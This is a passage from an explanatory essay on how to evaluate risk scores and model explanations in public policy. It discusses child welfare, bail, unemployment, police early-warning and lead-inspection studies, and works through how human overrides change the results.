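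### Better decisions without closer agreement

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a score improves children's lives, which interviews can't show. The randomized trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022, using a tool similar to Allegheny's. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, and they could see the score for only about half of the households, chosen at random. Workers knew what kind of data went into the score but received no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. They wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

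Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, or about three fewer per 100 children (p = 0.068). These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way of combining them, and none of the six showed a significant effect by itself at the usual 5% threshold.

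When teams could see the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% otherwise. The children these teams screened out also had somewhat less harm afterwards, although that difference was not quite significant. Unexpectedly, the teams didn't investigate more families overall, and they were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. A researcher who measured reliance by how closely decisions followed the score would therefore have concluded that the tool had no effect.

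Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to think about what had changed. The teams' notes make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it. With the score available, the share of discussions that mentioned timing, with words like "new" or "prior", was 4.3 percentage points higher, and the share that mentioned siblings or custody was 4.1 points higher. The second difference was only borderline significant, and the researchers picked the words with this kind of effect in mind.

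If this interpretation is right, the score helped by changing what people discussed. Asking the workers to predict the score would not have shown this. An explanation might help in the same way by pointing to a recent change in the family, or it might pull the discussion back to the old records the model used. No group in the trial saw an explanation, so the trial can't show which would happen.

In Allegheny, by contrast, decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived. The two agencies' rules may partly explain the difference, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to go against the highest scores, while the Colorado county encouraged workers to look at the score but left the decision to them. A simulation experiment would not distinguish the two agencies, because workers in both saw a number from 1 to 20.

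### A judge with a recommendation

American courts also use risk scores when deciding how to release arrested people. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) analyzes a trial in which a judge received, in randomly chosen cases, scores from a system called the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The trial compared cases with and without this information. It did not test whether explaining the scores made any difference.

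A fixed formula combined the scores with other considerations, including the local authorities' resources and how much risk of misbehavior they would tolerate, to produce the recommendation. The same person could therefore get the same scores but different recommendations in two places. Someone who could predict the scores perfectly would still need to know the local policy to predict the recommendation, and would then have to decide whether to agree with that recommendation.

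In the preliminary data, the information had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues later tested whether the recommendations made the decisions more accurate and found no improvement (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about the recommendations than a before-and-after comparison. But as Grimon and Mills point out, the trial evaluated only one judge, and another might use the same information differently.

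The trial also had no cases in which the formula decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to estimate statistically how well it would have done. The bail decision doesn't fully determine what happens next, since a defendant given cash bail may pay and go home. The link between the judge's choice and the defendant's later conduct is therefore less direct than in a laboratory task, where the researcher scores each answer.

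### Employment counselors in Portugal

Portugal's national employment agency uses a model to predict who will stay unemployed for 12 months or more. According to *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), the model uses economic trends and personal data such as age, profession and time out of work to label each person as low, medium or high risk. The label doesn't identify what help a person needs. A counselor then decides what to offer, for example retraining, help with a résumé or training in job search.

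In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) combined several research methods to study how counselors viewed and used a system that assesses the risk of long-term unemployment, including whether it detached them from the decision. They concluded that the promised benefits of such systems, such as equal treatment, are complicated to achieve inside a public agency.

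A study of perceptions and use can't show whether the counselors' choices helped people find work. Even later employment records would be hard to interpret. If a counselor gives useful training to someone labeled high-risk and that person finds a job in three months, the label looks like an error, although the counselor may have used it as intended.

Several of the same researchers then ran one of the rare field studies of explanations. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations slightly increased confidence. This is only weak evidence that explanations improve decisions, because the fraud analysts also became more confident with explanations and their decisions did not detectably improve. The more recent studies by Grimon and Mills and by Rittenhouse measured the effects of scores, not explanations.

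Many of the people who use these scores want explanations, often for purposes that a simulation test doesn't cover. In MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, a senior researcher on the earlier Colorado interface project says that screeners are more interested in why the model's prediction differs from their own view than in how the model works. Some of Allegheny's workers wanted help justifying a decision to the people it would affect, including the caseworker who has to visit the family without having seen the score.

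## Why public policy problems are hard to turn into proxy tasks

A screener who has to justify a decision to a caseworker and a developer looking for a fault in the model need different things from an explanation, so one proxy task is unlikely to serve both. In the 2023 version of *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani say that designing proxy tasks that capture the complexities of public policy problems can be hard. They say this in half a sentence and don't argue for it directly. But they have worked on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits, and their account of the data, users and goals provides most of an argument for it.

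They focus mainly on early warning systems, which pick out people or places at risk so an agency can step in before something goes wrong. Their running example is a system that identifies police officers who may need help or retraining.

### A warning system for police officers

*Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Helsby and colleagues, 2016) describes a real system of this kind from Charlotte, North Carolina. The police department there, with about 1,800 officers, already flagged officers by fixed thresholds, such as three uses of force within 90 days. The thresholds were the same for a midnight shift in a high-crime area and a morning shift in the business district. The researchers trained a model to predict which officers would have an adverse event in the next year, such as an unjustified use of force, a preventable car accident or a complaint that the department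 upheld. The model correctly flagged about 12% more of these officers than the old system did.

The model used eleven of the department's databases, with about 20 million records, including dispatches, arrests, traffic stops and training. A proxy task has to fit on a screen, so its designer will cut most of this, but the cuts also remove some of what makes a policy explanation hard to read. A mental health project described in the policy paper counted jail bookings over several periods, such as the last six months, 12 months and five years. Someone with a single booking two months ago would have a 1 in all three columns. A feature attribution might divide the credit among them, and a clinician could then mistake one event for three separate signs of risk, which couldn't happen in a task with two unrelated features.

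Limited capacity causes a different problem, because whether a case is selected depends on the other cases' scores. The mental health team could take on 200 people at a time, and a rental inspection team in another project could visit about 300 buildings a month. Programs like these use top-k selection, in which the agency serves the k highest-ranked cases. A participant who sees one officer's file and knows exactly how the model calculates the score still can't tell whether that officer is selected, unless the researcher also reveals the cutoff.

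The predicted outcomes are also fairly rare, so even a useful list contains many false alarms. *Aequitas* (2018), which presents a tool for checking models for bias, uses what appears to be the same police project as an example. The department had the resources to help 10% of its officers. Among the 100 officers the model ranked highest, precision was 0.28, so 72 had no recorded adverse event in the prediction period. As in the first fraud study, a test with equal numbers of officers with and without adverse events could mislead participants about how often to doubt the list.

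### Old data and missing outcomes

Early warning models learn from past data to forecast the future, and conditions change in between. The policy paper warns against the common practice of testing a model on randomly chosen records, because the model may then train on events that happened after the ones it has to predict. Proxy tasks can have a similar flaw if the practice and test cases come from the same years. Participants then only have to apply a pattern that still holds, whereas an agency's staff may be applying last year's pattern to this year's cases.

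Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, faced this problem in Allegheny County. Their model predicts which tenants facing eviction will need homelessness services within 12 months. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which describes the same project, the data run from January 2012 to August 2023, which includes the pandemic's temporary bans on evictions. The researchers checked the model in "shadow mode", running it on new cases without using the results. That shows whether the model still works, but not whether staff would still interpret its explanations correctly.

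A proxy task also needs a right answer for every case, and policy records often don't contain one. Charlotte's outcome data come from internal investigations, and Carton and colleagues list reasons to doubt such records are complete. Many departments screen complaints before logging them, officers have failed to report incidents, and Charlotte resolves almost all its cases without an outside agency. The county's rental assistance program had been helping only people who applied, so its list of applicants leaves out tenants who needed help but never asked.

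Past help can also distort the record. The policy paper cites a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Hospitals routinely gave these patients more intensive care, but the model had no information about that care. If a researcher used the same death records to score a proxy task, a doctor who treated asthma as a danger sign would score lower than one who ignored it.

It can also be unclear what the agency is trying to achieve. Some case studies found that citizens complained less after police departments introduced warning systems, but Carton and colleagues point out that officers may just have been doing less proactive policing. The department and the residents may disagree about whether that is an improvement. The designer of a proxy task has to decide what counts as an improvement before scoring any answers.

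Fairness is especially hard to include in a proxy task. Vajiac and colleagues wanted a model that was equitable across race and gender. They report that theirs was, and that it identified people in need at least 20% better than simpler ways of setting priorities. Equity between groups depends on the whole list of prioritized tenants, but a participant who judges one tenant at a time produces no such list. Combining many participants' separate answers would be weak evidence of how one team would divide a limited budget.

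### Five uses of an explanation

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* identifies five uses of explanations and rates the evidence for each. One star means that a method might apply, but no study with people has shown it to be effective for that use. Two stars mean that there is some evidence from simplified tasks or stand-in participants. Three stars mean that real users did the real task in a well-designed study and outcomes improved. The table gives the highest rating for each use. The uses and users come from the paper, and the questions are inferred from its descriptions of them.

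| Use | User in the police example | What a proxy would have to ask | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers | Does the model use information it couldn't have at the time of prediction? | 2 stars |
| Adoption | Ranking officer | Should the department rely on this model? | 1 star |
| Whether to intervene | Internal affairs division | Does this officer belong on the list? | 2 stars |
| How to intervene | Internal affairs division | Would training, counseling or different duties help this officer most? | 1 star |
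| Recourse | Flagged officer | Is my record right, and what could I change? | 2 stars in the paper's table, 1 in its text |

No use received three stars, even though one successful method is enough to raise the rating of its whole group. The text seems to be right about recourse, since it reports that no user studies exist and two stars require at least some. The ratings date from early 2023. The later trial with fraud analysts came much closer to meeting the paper's requirements, but it wouldn't have received a third star because it found no significant benefit from explanations.

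**Debugging.** A finished internal affairs record includes a code for how the case ended. A model trained on finished records may learn to rely on that code, which nobody will have when the model makes a real prediction. An explanation that listed the code near the top would expose the error. Forward simulation would not, because a participant who learned what the code meant could predict the faulty model's output very well. Researchers can build a better proxy fairly easily by planting a fault in real data and testing whether people find it. The policy paper criticizes earlier studies of this kind for using simplified tasks and online workers, but using working developers and a realistic dataset would answer much of that objection.

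**Adoption.** A ranking officer who decides whether to introduce the system needs an explanation of its overall behavior in familiar terms. The paper contrasts "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" with "positive first principal component of the arrest code", a statistical summary that would mean nothing to most police officers. Researchers have usually measured trust by asking participants to rate it. The paper cites Jacovi and colleagues, who argue that these ratings don't measure trust, because participants risk nothing by relying on the model.

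Even acceptance by real police leaders is weak evidence that a model is valid. Carton and colleagues charted the risk factors for five officers, all of whom had gone on to have an adverse event, and took the department's favorable response as a sign of the model's validity. A chart of false alarms might have looked just as convincing, and a leader deciding whether to adopt the model would need to see some of those too.

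**How to intervene.** Suppose the explanation for a flagged officer emphasizes recent dispatches, and the file shows several high-stress calls in a row. The department might move the officer to calmer duties for a while. To score this choice, a researcher would need to know how the same officer would have done after each of reassignment, training and counseling, but the records show what happened after only one of them. The explanation doesn't show which would work best either, because a feature can help predict an adverse event without causing it. A proxy task could compare participants' choices with those of experienced supervisors, but it would then measure agreement with supervisors, who may be wrong.

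**Recourse.** Counterfactual simulation tests nearly what an officer needs to know to lower their score. But some changes that lower the score do nothing for the public. Carton and colleagues say that officers can evade threshold systems by failing to act when they should or by not reporting what they did, and they see machine learning as better partly because officers can't easily game it. A very clear explanation could reduce that advantage. An officer who learned from it that unreported incidents don't count would do well on a simulation test.

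### Striking homes from an inspection list

The most studied use of explanations is deciding whether to intervene. The policy paper gives the example of lead hazards. If 5% of households have a hazard, and 30% of the homes a model selects do, the model is six times as good as choosing at random but still wrong about 70% of its selections. The hope is that inspectors will use the explanations and their own knowledge to remove some of these mistakes.

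In an invented example with the same precision, a team can inspect 300 homes a month, and 90 of the model's top 300 have hazards. The inspectors read the explanations and remove 50 homes that look safe, 10 of which have hazards. They replace these with the next 50 homes in the model's ranking, 13 of which have hazards.

| | Homes | Homes with hazards | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's list | 300 | 90 | 30% |
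| Struck | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Kept | 250 | 80 | 32% |
| Replacements | 50 | 13 | 26% |
| Final list | 300 | 93 | 31% |

The inspectors were right about 40 of the 50 homes they struck, yet they gained only three hazards, because 37 of the replacements were safe too. If m is the number of homes struck, s the hazard rate among them and r the hazard rate among the replacements, then

change in hazards found = m × (r − s)

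which here is 50 × (0.26 − 0.20) = 3. Overrides help only if r is greater than s. The inspectors can have real skill and still lose ground. Striking 50 homes at random would remove 15 hazards on average. If the inspectors removed 14, they would be doing slightly better than chance, but the team would find one hazard fewer than if it had left the list alone.

Forward simulation can't show any of this. On the list that inspectors receive, the task is trivial because the model selected all 300 homes, so "selected" is always the right answer. Mixing in unselected homes makes the task harder but no more informative. Two teams could both predict every score the model gives, yet one might strike 50 homes with 10 hazards among them and end up finding 93 hazards, while the other strikes 50 with 20 hazards and finds 83. Both teams would get perfect simulation scores, because the scoring uses neither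 s nor r.

Asking directly whether each home has a hazard would distinguish the two teams. But if the task ends there, the researcher still doesn't know r, and the first team's 80% accuracy in striking homes looks like a much bigger success than three extra hazards.

The agency will have trouble seeing the effect in its own records. It finds 93 hazards in the final 300 homes, but it doesn't know that the original list would have produced 90, because it never visits the struck homes. Even if it inspected them too, it would need about 770 struck homes and 770 replacements for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between a hazard rate of 20% and one of 26%. At 50 of each per month, that would take more than 15 months.

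A real case suggests that overrides can easily make decisions worse. For *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues worked with the department that inspects Boston's restaurants. The inspectors received lists of restaurants that either they or one of two algorithms had ranked highly. A preliminary draft of a later version, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), reports that the algorithms' picks had over 50% more violations than the inspectors' own, but that inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks. In the terms of the formula, s was probably higher than r.

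The researchers checked whether inspectors had other good reasons for their choices, such as shortening their trips, catching up on overdue inspections or concentrating on more serious violations, and found little sign that they did. The published version, by Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), concludes that inspectors overrode recommendations partly to serve the organization's other goals, without improving outcomes. Violations are found only where inspectors go, but the researchers found little evidence that this could explain the full difference. The department hadn't told inspectors that the recommendations came from algorithms, so the study can't show whether explanations would have led to better overrides.

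### Improving the proxy step by step

A researcher could try to build a better proxy for the lead inspections, starting from an ordinary simulation task in which online participants see one home at a time. The researcher would first change the question from what the model will output to whether the home has a hazard. This is easy if the agency already has inspection results for the homes in the test.

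A proxy task needs the real base rate, because a different one can reverse the conclusion about overrides. In the example, the inspectors struck 40 of the 210 safe homes (19%) and 10 of the 90 hazardous ones (11%). The overrides did a little good, since 20% of the struck homes were hazardous, compared with 26% of the replacements. In a test of 300 homes where half were hazardous, the same rates would lead inspectors to strike about 29 safe homes and 17 hazardous ones. The hazard rate among struck homes would then be 37%, against the same 26% among the replacements, and the researcher would conclude that the overrides do harm.

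The study should copy the 30% rate of hazardous homes on the inspectors' list, since that is what inspectors see at work, rather than the 5% rate among all households. This realistic rate requires a larger study. To include 100 hazardous homes, a researcher needs 333 cases, compared with 200 in a balanced test. Using the 5% rate by mistake would require 2,000.

The next step is to give participants the whole ranked list and a fixed number of visits, so that when they remove one home, another takes its place. Of the five changes, this adds the most, because the result is now the number of hazards the team would find. The time required also starts to rise steeply. At two minutes per home, reading 300 files takes ten hours and produces a single total.

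A list of 30 homes with five strikes would take only an hour, but the expected gain would shrink to 0.3 hazards. Chance would typically change the result by more than one hazard, so the researcher would need a great many lists. The researcher also needs to know which lower-ranked homes have hazards. The agency may never have visited them, and inspecting them now means sending inspectors to homes where they expect to find fewer hazards.

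**Expert users.** Online participants can combine an explanation only with general knowledge. An inspector might see "old windows" near the top of the list and remember that the landlord replaced all the windows on that street last spring. Field studies of child welfare screeners suggest that many overrides are based on this sort of knowledge. But a study with inspectors takes them away from inspections. Eight inspectors reading one full list each would spend 80 working hours on it, and eight is still a small sample.

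Real inspectors need the real addresses to use what they know, but an inspector who recognizes an address from an old case may also remember what the inspection found. The researcher could hide the addresses or use cases from another district, but either would remove much of the reason for recruiting inspectors.

**Unequal errors.** So far every hazard has counted equally, but lead is more urgent in a home with a toddler than in one with no children. Suppose the agency counts a hazard three times if a young child lives in the home. Young children live in 6 of the 10 hazardous homes the inspectors removed and in 3 of the 13 hazardous replacements.

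- Value struck: 6 × 3 + 4 = 22
- Value added: 3 × 3 + 10 = 19

The team finds three more hazards than before but does worse by the agency's standard. That verdict depends on the weight someone chooses, however. With a weight of 1.5, the value added would be 14.5 and the value struck 13, which reverses the verdict. An agency that hasn't agreed on its priorities can't supply the weight, and a researcher who picks one is making a policy decision.

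With all these changes, the proxy task becomes a trial with professionals on past cases and costs about as much. It still leaves out supervisors, workload and complaints from the people who have to act on the decision, all of which affected what staff did in the field studies. The first two changes, to the question and the base rate, cost little, so researchers seldom have a good reason to skip them when outcomes are known. Whether the other changes are worth making depends on how important the result is.

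### Where a partial proxy is enough

A proxy task doesn't have to capture the whole problem if it reliably answers one part of it. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* grants that standard test problems play a crucial role in developing and refining methods, but objects to treating success on them as evidence that a method will help an agency.

The inspection formula allows a partial test of the explanations. If the model ranks homes sensibly, the next 50 will be no more hazardous on average than the 300 above them, so r is at most 30%. Overrides therefore can't help unless the struck homes have a hazard rate below 30%. A researcher can check this without new inspections or data on lower-ranked homes by using an old list that the agency inspected in full. Inspectors from elsewhere see the homes with the explanations and strike 50, and the researcher looks up the results. If the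 struck homes are clearly as hazardous as the rest, the explanations have failed and a bigger trial is unnecessary.

Success in this test would only justify further testing, since s might be 28% when r is 26%. The researcher would also have to run the test with the scores alone, because inspectors may be just as good at striking safe homes without explanations. Baer and colleagues make a similar case for forward simulation as a minimal requirement, but the requirement here follows from the decision itself, so an explanation that fails it can't increase the number of hazards found by this kind of override.

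Other parts of the problem can also be tested separately. A department can find out whether its officers understand the wording of an explanation without testing any decisions. Developers can look for planted leaks. A researcher can also put an error in a flagged officer's record and test whether the officer spots it.

Before an explanation method is used in a real program, the four researchers want a study that meets the four requirements set out earlier: a real task, real data, real users and a design that isolates the explanation's effect. None of the five existing studies they examined met all four. Two tested readable models on real problems with real data but involved no users. The researchers don't always apply their requirements strictly. They credit the apartment-price experiments with real users, although the participants were online workers with no special knowledge of property.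 They fault those experiments mainly because nobody had shown how estimating a price related to an actual decision.

They also sketch a study that would satisfy the requirements, which makes it a good test of how demanding those are. A county mental health center can offer help to about 100 people a month. A model ranks people released from jail in the last two years by their risk of returning within 12 months. Clinicians from the county's crisis team review past cases and choose whom to contact. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* has them do this under three conditions:

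1. The person's data only.
2. The data and the risk score.
3. The data, the score and an explanation.

Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. With enough clinicians, the researchers would randomly assign each one to a condition. Agencies rarely have that many, so the paper suggests assigning cases instead, with the limitation that the study then can't show whether, for example, new and experienced clinicians use explanations differently.

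The measure is precision, the share of the chosen people who return to jail. As described, the design doesn't require clinicians to fill all 100 places, and without that rule precision can mislead. A clinician who chose only the 20 surest cases and was right about 12 would have a precision of 60%, while one who filled every place and was right about 35 would have a precision of 35% but reach almost three times as many people at risk. The inspection example has the same problem. Precision rises from 30% to 32% as soon as the inspectors remove the 50 homes from the list, before anyone knows whether the replacements are better or worse. Requiring a full list in every condition fixes this without any drawback.

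Other gaps are harder to close. The researchers leave equity out of the example for simplicity, though they say real projects often include it. People at high risk aren't necessarily the ones outreach would help most. Some people in the old records may have stayed out of jail because someone had already helped them, so a clinician who chose them for good reasons would lose points.

Even this design is a partial proxy, because the clinicians would be reviewing past cases and their choices wouldn't affect anyone. A live trial would avoid this problem, but the researchers would have to wait 12 months after each month's outreach to learn who had returned to jail. By then the county might have retrained the model or changed its arrest policy.
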